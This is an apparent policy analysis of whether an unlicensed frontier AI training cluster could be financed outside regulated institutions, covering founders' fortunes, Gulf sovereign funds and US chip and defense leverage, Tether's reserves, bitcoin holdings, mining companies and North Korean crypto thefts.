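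Musk's voting control of SpaceX does not protect the company from a government. A court can order its directors to stop a project even if Musk objects, and can fine or imprison those who refuse. Engineers, accountants and suppliers would also have to risk prosecution to help him. A founder using personal money would need fewer people to agree, which makes a private fortune more worrying than a listed company's cash.

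How much the threat of seizure deters a founder depends partly on how much wealth the founder has left after buying the cluster. Suppose an owner has wealth *W*, spends *C* on the cluster, and expects governments to seize the rest with probability *q*. The expected loss, not counting the cluster, is *q*(*W* − *C*). If *q* is 50% and *C* is $50 billion, an owner with $300 billion expects to lose $125 billion, but one with $60 billion expects to lose only $5 billion. The threat is weakest against people who can only just afford a cluster, but they would have to spend nearly everything they have on it, and very few rich people have shown any sign of being willing to do that.

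The Brazilian case is mild evidence that defiant founders back down. Musk attacked the judge in public for months, but Starlink obeyed within days when its Brazilian business was at risk. But the stakes were small on both sides compared with what a founder might hope to gain from an unlicensed training run.

States have more often accepted such losses. Russia continued its war after losing access to $300 billion, even though withdrawing might have recovered the money. Already frozen assets also cannot deter a second offense unless the governments holding them offer to return some. Against a government that expects a military advantage from AI, the threat of a freeze would probably matter less than control over the chips.

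### Pooling smaller fortunes

Ten people could split a $50 billion cost, and many more people could afford $5 billion than the full amount. Each backer would have less at stake and could sell fewer shares, which would lower share prices less. Musk found co-investors for about $7 billion of the Twitter purchase, so wealthy people will sometimes back a famous founder's expensive and risky project.

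But Twitter was a lawful company, and its investors could sue if Musk cheated them. Backers of an ungoverned cluster might find no court willing to hear them, so they would have to trust the founder with the money and the finished model. A pool of backers would also be harder to keep secret. If each of ten backers had an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 40%. Investigators could then trace that person's payment to the others.

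Pooling money would work better with a few very large backers than with many small ones, especially if the large backers already knew each other and held cash. Cryptocurrency holders might be able to pay without a stockbroker. Six Gulf governments together reportedly used state funds to buy $15–17 billion of shares in a single company, SpaceX, in its initial sale, according to LaRivee and Petit. That is about a third of the price of a frontier cluster.

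## Gulf sovereign wealth funds and Washington's hold over them

The Gulf governments that bought SpaceX's shares own some of the largest investment funds in the world. They also have cheap energy, empty land and rulers who can approve a project without asking shareholders or voters. Premise 5 is that investors who could pay for a cluster alone have too much within regulators' reach to risk it. If any investors are an exception, these governments are the obvious candidates. Whether they are depends mainly on how much of their money they could spend quickly and how much of it the United States could take away.

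### What the funds own and what they could spend

A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's savings, which in the Gulf come mostly from oil and gas. Four funds matter most for AI:

| Fund | Government | Total assets | Main AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | About $330 billion (end of 2024) | Co-founded MGX; owns stakes in data center companies |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Not published; aims to manage $100 billion | Stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic; a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's American data center venture |
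| Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Saudi Arabia | About $913 billion (end of 2024) | Owns the AI company Humain |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Qatar | Over $500 billion, by outside estimates | A stake in Anthropic; a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture with Brookfield |

Mubadala's total assets would cover six frontier clusters at $50 billion each, and PIF's would cover 18. But PIF's total includes shares in the state oil company, an airline and Neom, an unfinished city. Only about 17% of its investments were abroad in 2024, and in September 2023 it reportedly had around $15 billion in cash, less than a third of the price of a cluster.

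Humain's search for partners suggests that money is still tight. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi newspaper, reports that the company wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors and plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centers. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centers would cost about $228 billion, a quarter of PIF's assets. Humain may also want partners for their customers and expertise, but PIF evidently doesn't intend to pay for all the data centers alone.

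Abu Dhabi has more money available. Besides Mubadala and MGX, it owns the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which holds about $1 trillion by outside estimates, much of it in shares and bonds that the fund could sell. Mubadala alone invested about $29 billion in 2024, according to Global SWF, a firm that tracks state funds. A cluster would cost less than Mubadala would invest in two years at that rate.

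The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, makes these sums less certain. It raised oil prices, which helped any exporter that could still ship. But all of Qatar's liquefied gas has to leave through the Strait of Hormuz, next to Iran, and every Gulf government now has to buy air defenses. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, calling the war an "economic earthquake" for countries that had marketed themselves as safe havens. Abu Dhabi could probably still pay for one cluster without borrowing, but Saudi Arabia would have to postpone other projects.

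### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi is already building a frontier cluster with American help. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The lead company is G42, an AI firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

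The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, should cost $30 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate for a gigawatt of facility power. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). This arrangement lets either government stop the cluster. The UAE controls the land and electricity, and the United States can order OpenAI and Oracle, as American companies, to refuse a customer or end a training run.

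The UAE could try to take over the machines, much as oil-producing states nationalized foreign oil companies in the 1970s. American courts could do little about chips on a site guarded by Emirati soldiers. The new operators would need engineers and would probably get no more American chips, but one generation of chips remains good enough for the largest training runs for perhaps two years. Relying on American operators therefore gives Washington strong control while the UAE wants to cooperate, but would do little to stop the UAE if it decided to break with Washington completely.

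The UAE does not yet have much to seize. G42's subsidiary Khazna has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts, and is now testing them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. This was reported on December 8, 2026, almost 19 months after the campus was announced (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). Electricity shouldn't prevent the UAE from finishing the first gigawatt. The full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country now does (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so one gigawatt would need about 5% of current demand.

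In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Sources told Reuters that the UAE will probably respond by spreading the remaining capacity over several sites, and that it is considering air defenses and underground halls. G42 says that work is going as planned. If the sources are right, the new sites will be harder for Iran to bomb, but also harder for anyone else to watch by satellite or attack.

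### How G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers

G42 once bought equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American officials worried that advanced technology would pass through G42 to China. In October 2023 the United States extended its license requirement for AI chips to much of the Middle East, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

Two months later G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Early in 2024 G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments, although another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, reportedly took over the fund that had held them. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Both governments helped shape an agreement that accompanied the investment and set binding rules on cybersecurity, export controls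 and data protection, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

G42's change of suppliers is the best evidence that control over chips can change what a Gulf company does. The United States did not sanction G42 or freeze its assets. But the trade was easy, because G42 gave up weaker suppliers to get better ones. Asking a Gulf government to give up a training run it considered vital would be a much larger demand.

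### The chips for G42 and Humain

The American government released chips in stages:

| Date | Decision or delivery |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Preliminary deal, reportedly for up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42 |
| October 2025 | First licenses under the deal, all for sites that American companies operate |
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain |
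| May 2026 | The UAE's ambassador confirms that a first batch has arrived |
| July 2026 | License-free chips for UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies |
| April 6, 2027 | License-free access for G42 and Core42 ends unless Washington extends it |

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that G42 was to receive none of the chips in the first licenses. The U.S. Department of Commerce later approved both G42 and Humain in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, allowing each company to buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

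The 35,000 chips would fill only about 70 megawatts, based on the estimate in Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) that a gigawatt takes roughly 500,000. They would cost about $1.7 billion at Bernstein's price per rack. They would not fill the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi, so most of the chips there will presumably arrive under approvals held by American companies. Talal Al Kaissi, who negotiated for G42, said the campus would need "a lot more", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025).

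Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish. The Middle East Institute memo urges the department to publish them, mainly to help investors plan. G42 (2025) describes a chip compliance system that follows the department's guidelines. G42 is also testing a system to show American officials, in real time, who is using American chips in the UAE. The UAE Embassy claims that every workload on the cluster is tracked.

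These conditions are meant to keep Chinese users out, so a G42 engineer who trained a dangerous model for an approved customer might not break any of them. But if the tracking system works as well as the embassy claims, its records would reveal a very large training run. The United States could then enforce an AI license by adding a condition to the export approvals, which would be easier than teaching banks to recognize unlicensed computing.

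### The July 2026 rule and its deadline

The July rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), gives G42 and Core42 license-free access for only 270 days. To keep it, they must become American companies or apply for a new approval. The rule doesn't explain what becoming an American company means, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 has considered selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

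The deadline favors Washington because G42 loses its special access if American officials do nothing. If G42 becomes an American company, the United States can regulate it directly, wherever it builds. The rule covers only the UAE, so Humain gets nothing from it.

The approval for UAE government agencies poses a greater risk of an ungoverned cluster. It covers the armed forces and has no end date. State-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify, but a ministry could in principle order chips for its own cluster without an American operator. American rules against certain uses and users would still apply. The Commerce Department could also cancel the approval quickly, since it issued the rule without public consultation and put it into force the same day. An order for half a million chips would take many deliveries, which would give officials time to notice.

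In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center that supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). That is far less than a thousandth of the computing power of Colossus 2. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict exports to it or downgrade its status, so the UAE could lose what it gained in July.

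### Other American means of pressure

Gulf funds also keep a lot of wealth in the United States. The July rule's introduction values the UAE's direct investment there at over $1 trillion. That is more than Mubadala and MGX own together, so it must include other investors and probably ordinary shares and bonds. The president could freeze such assets under the 1977 emergency powers act. If the UAE saw a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, its expected loss would be $100 billion, twice the price of a frontier cluster. The UAE has also pledged $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States, which would give it more to lose. But a freeze on that scale would frighten other foreign investors in America, so a threat to block one fund or company would be more believable.

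The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can attach conditions to foreign investments in sensitive American companies, and the president can block the investments. CFIUS's review of G42's $335 million stake in the American chip company Cerebras held up Cerebras's plans to go public until the committee cleared the stake in March 2025. CFIUS could similarly approve a fund's next stake in an AI lab only if the fund promises not to finance unlicensed clusters. Morgan Lewis expects that the July rule may spare the UAE government some mandatory filings, but not G42 or Core42. The committee has less influence over a fund that stops investing in American companies.

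All three countries fix their currencies to the dollar. To hold a fixed rate, a central bank must have enough dollars to buy its own currency from anyone who wants to sell. If the US Treasury threatened a large Emirati bank with secondary sanctions, depositors might change their dirhams into dollars all at once. The central bank would then have to spend its reserves, and losing access to American banks would harm it most at that point. But a banking crisis in a friendly oil exporter would also hurt the United States, and a Gulf government that saw the threat coming could move some reserves elsewhere.

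Defense is probably Washington's strongest source of leverage after chips. The Stargate UAE site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region. An American president could delay deliveries of missile interceptors or spare parts, which a country under Iranian attack cannot easily replace. Washington would be reluctant to do this because it needs the bases. A ruler who no longer trusted American protection might also want advanced AI even more.

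### Whether American companies need Gulf money too much

American labs want Gulf investment, which could make Washington less willing to use any of these powers. In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for chips. The UAE Embassy quotes Brett McGurk, a former White House official, as doubting that America can win the AI race without partners who have "massive capital". McGurk advises Cisco, a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus.

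Personal business ties may also matter. In 2025 MGX paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family. The payment gives critics a reason to doubt that the president would punish Abu Dhabi, though it doesn't show that chip policy was influenced.

The July rule supports the argument because it gave G42 easier access to chips without making the security conditions public. The November rule's history also supports it. The Commerce Department delayed that rule for about a year, even though Trump had approved action three times, according to an Axios report relayed by Inquisitr. The commerce secretary feared trade tension with China, but worries about losing Gulf investment could cause a similar delay.

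Gulf money matters less to the industry as a whole than to OpenAI. Even $30 billion is only about 4% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend on capital projects this year. A fund that threatened to leave would also have trouble recovering its existing investment, since it would need buyers for large stakes in private companies.

The American companies want more chips for data centers they will operate or rent. They would gain nothing from an Emirati cluster that excluded them and trained a rival model. Their lobbying therefore makes Washington more generous toward supervised campuses but gives it little reason to tolerate an ungoverned one. That could change if an American lab hoped to use a Gulf site to avoid rules at home, but a license requirement for American companies could also cover their work in Abu Dhabi.

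### Whether Chinese chips are an alternative

The other argument against American control is that Gulf buyers can turn to Huawei if Washington refuses them. The threat doesn't have to be very credible to influence American officials, who want Gulf countries to build with American technology. The Middle East Institute memo, for example, recommends clear export standards partly so that emerging markets will choose American technology over Chinese.

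But Chinese chips are far too scarce to build a frontier cluster. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would not fill a cluster the size of Colossus 2. If Beijing allowed Huawei to export a tenth of that output, a Gulf buyer would get about 88,000 H100-equivalents in a year, slightly more than Huawei had at Horinger in August.

Chinese companies want more chips than they can get at home. American suppliers sought permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026; Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). Some buyers may prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and applications can exaggerate demand. But if Chinese companies want millions of foreign chips, China is unlikely to have enough to sell for a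 frontier cluster.

But approving chip sales to China could also make an American refusal to sell to a Gulf state less effective. If Tencent and Alibaba fill their data centers with American chips, Huawei will have more of its own to export. For now the effect is probably small, since it was unclear in November how many of the approved chips had reached China.

A Gulf fund that bought from Huawei would also risk its supply of American chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips, and its ambassador in Washington says the country is "not hedging". The ambassador has a diplomatic reason to say so, but most of the UAE's planned computing does depend on American chips and operators. To switch to Huawei, the UAE would have to give up as many as 500,000 American chips a year, which would draw roughly a gigawatt of power, for far fewer, weaker ones.

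### What the funds are likelier to finance

Gulf funds are much more likely to finance supervised computing, in America and the Gulf, than a cluster that the United States opposes. They can already own shares in the leading labs and host some of the largest data centers outside the United States. Financing an ungoverned cluster would put both at risk, and the cluster might not be able to get a second generation of chips. Premise 5 therefore holds for the Gulf at present, mainly because Gulf states rely on the United States for chips and defense rather than because of the funds' investments in America.

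Washington's hold would weaken most if China had a large supply of AI chips to export. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, a tenth of Huawei's 2030 output would be enough for a cluster about the size of Colossus 2, and Beijing might offer that share to a Gulf state that felt badly treated by Washington. If that state lost American military protection, it would have less to lose by accepting.

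Washington's hold over the Gulf can help enforce AI rules only if the United States supports those rules. If European countries required a license for large training runs and Washington refused to recognize the requirement, an American lab could do an unlicensed run in Abu Dhabi with Emirati money and American chips. The cluster would be outside the European rules, and Washington would have no reason to stop it.

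## Cryptocurrency fortunes and mining companies as a source of funds

Companies, founders and Gulf funds keep most of their wealth in banks, shares and bonds, where governments can find it and often freeze it. Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can hold without a bank. A network of computers keeps a public record of every coin, and anyone who knows a coin's private key, a secret number, can spend it. Large enough cryptocurrency holdings would undermine premise 2, that outside money comes from regulated institutions, and premise 4, that the substitutes are too small or too expensive.

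### Early holders' coins

The largest fortune of this kind probably belongs to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin. Researchers estimate that Nakamoto mined about 1.1 million bitcoins in the network's first years and has spent almost none. At $44,600 each, the price after a brief recovery in early December 2026, they would be worth $49 billion, almost exactly the price of a frontier cluster. Nakamoto may be dead, however, or may have lost the keys needed to spend the coins.

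Other early holders do sell. In July 2025 the American financial firm Galaxy Digital sold more than 80,000 bitcoins for an investor who had owned them since Bitcoin's early years. The sale raised over $9 billion, and the market price fell by only a few percent. At December's lower price the same coins would bring in about $3.6 billion, which is too little for a frontier cluster but would pay for 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the largest site in September 2024.

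Raising $50 billion would be much harder. At $44,600 each, the holder would have to sell 1.1 million bitcoins, 14 times as many as Galaxy sold and more than 5% of all that exist. If the sale lowered the average price by 15%, the holder would have to sell 1.3 million, or 1.7 million to keep $50 billion after American tax.

Bitcoin had also lost about half its value in a month, falling below $41,000 on December 5, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). AFP's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) put the price at $52,838 two days earlier. The US National Security Agency had urged faster upgrades to encryption because of advances in AI, and investors worried about the cryptography that protects their coins.

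Borrowing made the fall worse. Within 24 hours, exchanges closed more than $4.48 billion of cryptocurrency bets that traders had made with borrowed money, according to CoinDesk. A holder who tried to sell $50 billion that week would have pushed the price down much further. The holder could instead spread the sale over a year or two, but would risk another fall in the meantime.

In the same CoinDesk report, Geoffrey Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered estimates that about 2 million bitcoins are in privately held wallets with exposed public keys. Anyone who learned to calculate a private key from a public one could take those coins, which probably include many of the oldest. There is no public evidence that AI has broken Bitcoin's cryptography, but a fortune in old coins is now a riskier way to fund a five-year plan.

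An early holder who sells on this scale needs a large exchange or broker, such as Galaxy, a public company in New York. These firms have to check their customers much as banks do. An honest holder could pass the checks, just as a billionaire could by documenting a fortune made in software. But the firm would learn who was selling, and anyone watching the public record of transactions would see coins move for the first time in 15 years.

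### What Tether owns and what it owes

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to exchange each coin for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. Tether, which has its headquarters in El Salvador, is the largest issuer. It takes customers' dollars, gives them coins called USDT, invests the dollars and keeps the income. 品傳媒's *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives its position on September 30, 2026:

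| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| US government debt, held directly and indirectly | $132.4 billion |
| Gold | $19.1 billion |
| Secured loans | $14.2 billion |
| Bitcoin | $8.4 billion |
| Other assets | $17.4 billion |
| Total assets | $191.5 billion |
| Owed, almost all of it to coin holders | $183.5 billion |
| Surplus | $7.95 billion |

Tether's assets would buy nearly four frontier clusters, but it owes 96% of their value to other people. The surplus would pay for about a sixth of one cluster. Tether earned $1.5 billion in the third quarter and $4.5 billion in the first nine months of the year, so at that pace it would need more than eight years to earn the price of a cluster. Its yearly profit would be about $6 billion, which would not cover the $7–13 billion yearly cost of staying at the frontier. Most of the income comes from US government debt and short loans secured by bonds, according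 to InternetUA's *Tether отримала $1,5 млрд прибутку за ІІІ квартал* (2026), so lower US interest rates would reduce it.

The surplus is also less secure than it looks. It grew by about $3.8 billion in a quarter when Tether earned $1.5 billion, so much of the growth presumably came from higher prices for its gold and bitcoin. Tether valued its bitcoins at $83,621 each, which implies that it had about 100,000. At $44,600 each, they would be worth $3.9 billion less, which would halve the surplus if nothing else changed. The September figures come from an accounting firm's check of Tether's finances as they stood on a single day. Tether said in August that KPMG had completed the company's first full audit (Kharif, 2026, *Crypto firm Tether says KPMG completes long-promised audit*).

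Tether could in principle buy a cluster with its customers' money. If it spent $50 billion of its reserves, it would own chips and buildings worth about that much, but its cash, short-term deposits and similar assets would fall from $139.6 billion to about $90 billion, enough to repay only half of its coin holders on demand. If holders found out, they would have good reason to ask for their dollars before others did. Tether says it paid out $7 billion in 48 hours in 2022, when the collapse of another stablecoin frightened its customers. An ungoverned cluster would be very hard to sell, so it would be little help in meeting such withdrawals.

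The secured loans are a more realistic source of money. Tether already makes these loans from its reserves and is not a bank under American or European supervision, so it is a partial exception to premise 2. But even if one builder received all $14.2 billion, the money would cover only 28% of the cost of a frontier cluster.

### Tether's AI chips and the American stablecoin law

Tether has already financed AI chips on a smaller scale. In 2023 it lent €575 million to Northern Data, a German company that rents out computing, and became its largest shareholder. Northern Data bought more than 20,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which together have between 1% and 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2. In November 2025 Rumble, an American video company in which Tether also owns a large stake, agreed to buy Northern Data. Northern Data bought the chips lawfully for data centers in Europe, where governments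 can regulate them.

The United States passed its first federal stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. Licensed issuers must back every coin with cash, short-term government debt or a few similarly safe assets. They cannot count gold, bitcoin or a data center toward these reserves. They must also follow anti-money-laundering rules and be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered to.

A foreign issuer may offer coins in the United States only if it can carry out American orders and its home country has comparable rules. The main provisions take effect by January 2027, and American exchanges have until July 2028 to stop offering coins that don't comply. Daodu (2026) lists the coming rules among the tests of Tether's reserve cushion in *Tether Made $1.5 Billion in Q3 and Doubled Its Reserve Cushion*.

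The law has little effect on USDT that circulates only among foreigners. It also protects customers' reserves but doesn't restrict what an issuer's owners do with their profits, so Tether's owners could put their dividends into an ungoverned cluster without touching the reserves. At $6 billion a year, though, they would need partners or a long time to fund one.

### Whether Tether would obey Washington

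USDT is easier to freeze than most bank deposits because Tether can block any address on the network without asking the owner's bank. After thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, Tether and Circle, another large issuer, froze more than $2.38 billion of coins the same day, according to Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026). Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion of that. Not all the frozen wallets belonged to the thieves (Daodu, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, 2026).

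Garantex, a Russian exchange under American and European sanctions, is a better precedent than the Binance case for a cluster whose owner had stolen nothing. In March 2025 Tether froze about $28 million of USDT in Garantex's wallets, and the exchange suspended its services. The Binance case involved stolen coins, and freezing those is good for an issuer's reputation, so it doesn't prove that Tether would act where there was no theft.

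Tether also has a strong reason to cooperate. About 69% of its assets are US government debt, and the New York firm Cantor Fitzgerald has long held much of that debt for the company. If the Treasury blocked those assets, Tether could not repay most of its customers. Premise 5, that anyone able to fund a cluster alone has too many assets within regulators' reach, fits Tether even better than the Gulf funds.

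A stablecoin issuer outside the United States might refuse to obey Washington. The issuer of A7A5, a stablecoin worth one ruble that launched in 2025 and was backed by deposits at a sanctioned Russian bank, would have no reason to comply. Only about $500 million of A7A5 was in circulation in late 2025, but the same coins can be spent many times, so payments over a year could total more than that if a chip supplier wanted rubles.

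### Why mining companies borrowed

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that maintain the network's public record, and they earn new coins and fees in return. The University of Cambridge estimated in 2025 that mining used 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 16 gigawatts. In theory, that could power more than a dozen frontier clusters, though miners use it at many separate sites.

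Mining computers cannot train AI models. A miner that wants to enter AI offers its land, buildings and connection to the power grid. Three of the five Google-backed data center projects for Anthropic belong to miners. Epoch AI lists the size of each loan:

| Company | Site | IT power | Project debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | Lake Mariner, New York | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Hut 8 | River Bend, Louisiana | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
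| Cipher | Barber Lake, Texas | 207 MW | $1.73 billion |

The miners' income would have covered little of this $8.2 billion. TeraWulf's revenue was $76.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $44.8 million in the second, according to Griffin's *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026). A year at the third-quarter rate would bring in $305 million, less than a tenth of its Lake Mariner debt and 0.6% of the price of a frontier cluster. TeraWulf also reported a gain of about $728 million on warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, but this brought in no cash, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026).

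Computing leases have replaced mining as TeraWulf's main business. Its third-quarter lease revenue rose from $7.2 million to $63 million in a year, while revenue from mining and other digital assets fell by 69.5% to $13.2 million, according to 金融界's *TeraWulf三季度总营收7623万美元超预期 HPC租赁收入占比升至83%* (2026). NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher recorded its first lease revenue in the same quarter and has a contract worth $9.1 billion. Hut 8 (2026) told investors that it had secured more funding without issuing new shares.

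Core Scientific, a fourth miner, has moved further into renting space and power for other companies' computers. The company took in $215.4 million in revenue from this in the quarter and billed customers for 485 megawatts, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026).

These companies had cryptocurrency, industrial sites and strong incentives to grow, yet they still borrowed billions of dollars from institutional lenders, which is good evidence for premise 2. A miner's lenders can also object to a new tenant.

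A mine in a permissive state could still help an ungoverned builder by shortening construction, which would give governments less time to notice. Epoch AI stresses that a site with power, permits and equipment is worth far more than empty land. Starting from a mine would save little money, however, because buildings and their equipment make up only about a third of a cluster's cost, and a mine would need extensive rebuilding to cool AI chips. Such deals are more likely when the bitcoin price is low, because miners then earn less from their coins and have more reason to accept an unusual tenant.

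### Stolen coins

The FBI blames North Korea for the Binance theft, the largest in the cryptocurrency industry's history. The thieves took more than $6.3 billion, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. That is about a seventh of Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion for a gigawatt of server power. Suspected North Korean thefts from 2021 to 2026 total more than $13 billion, about a quarter of the cost of a $50 billion cluster.

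North Korea does not keep all of it. Governments and companies have recovered or frozen very different shares of the largest thefts:

| Theft | Amount stolen | Frozen or recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex, 2016 | About 120,000 bitcoins | About 94,000 bitcoins, six years later |
| Ronin, 2022 | Over $600 million | About $30 million within six months |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.4 billion | About 4% frozen after two months |
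| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | Over $2.9 billion within a month |

(Investigators have not linked the Bitfinex theft to North Korea. An American couple pleaded guilty to laundering the coins.)

The Binance thieves lost a much larger share of what they stole than the Bybit thieves did, probably because they took more stablecoins. Most of what Tether, Circle and the authorities froze was in coins that an issuer could block. Almost everything the Bybit thieves took was ether, the Ethereum network's currency, which has no issuer to block it.

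The $2.9 billion figure comes from the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) and combines coins that have been frozen, seized or returned. The thieves no longer control the frozen coins, but Binance has not yet got them back. The government has asked a court for ownership of $1.1 billion of Circle's coins, and *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026) explains, using court filings, why even that is complicated.

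About $3.4 billion is still missing. Greig quotes Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI deputy director, who thinks recovering much more will be extremely hard. The security researcher Michael Barnhart told Greig that the group quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so North Korea will probably end up with less than the full amount. Its share might still pay for most of a cluster the size of the 2024 record. North Korea, like Huawei, would have more trouble getting that many chips than getting the money.

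### Turning coins into hardware

Anyone funding a cluster with cryptocurrency, however they acquired it, has to buy chips, turbines and transformers. The companies that make this equipment pay their workers, suppliers and taxes in ordinary money, so they want customers to pay in it too. There are also few of these companies, and they have plenty of orders. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers wait years for delivery. A supplier with a long queue has no reason to accept cryptocurrency from an unfamiliar customer.

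Some suppliers accept cryptocurrency. Bitmain, the leading Chinese maker of mining machines, has long taken it as payment. In 2024 Tether financed a $45 million shipment of crude oil, which suggests that cryptocurrency can pay for physical goods in bulk. Paying for a frontier cluster would take about 1,100 deals of that size.

If a server maker accepted USDT, the buyer's payment would no longer have to go through a bank in New York, and American officials would lose a chance to screen the names of the people involved. The server maker would still have to pay Nvidia in dollars, so it would need to convert most of the coins through an exchange or Tether, and either could ask where they came from. It would also still have to follow export controls and know who would use the chips. A smuggler who ignored those rules might be willing to take coins, but the recent smuggling cases involved far too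 few chips to fill a frontier cluster.

A buyer could not easily use cryptocurrency to buy chips from China either. The Chinese government banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, so a Chinese chipmaker that openly accepted coins would risk trouble with the authorities. If the government supported the sale, the buyer could pay in yuan instead.

Changes in the price of bitcoin are another problem for a purchase that takes a year. $50 billion was worth about 600,000 bitcoins at the end of September and more than 1.2 million on December 5. A builder who set aside just enough coins in September, planning to sell them as each delivery arrived, could have afforded only about half a cluster at the December price. Selling all the coins at the start would remove that risk, but the builder would then hold dollars, which a bank could freeze, or stablecoins, which Tether could freeze.
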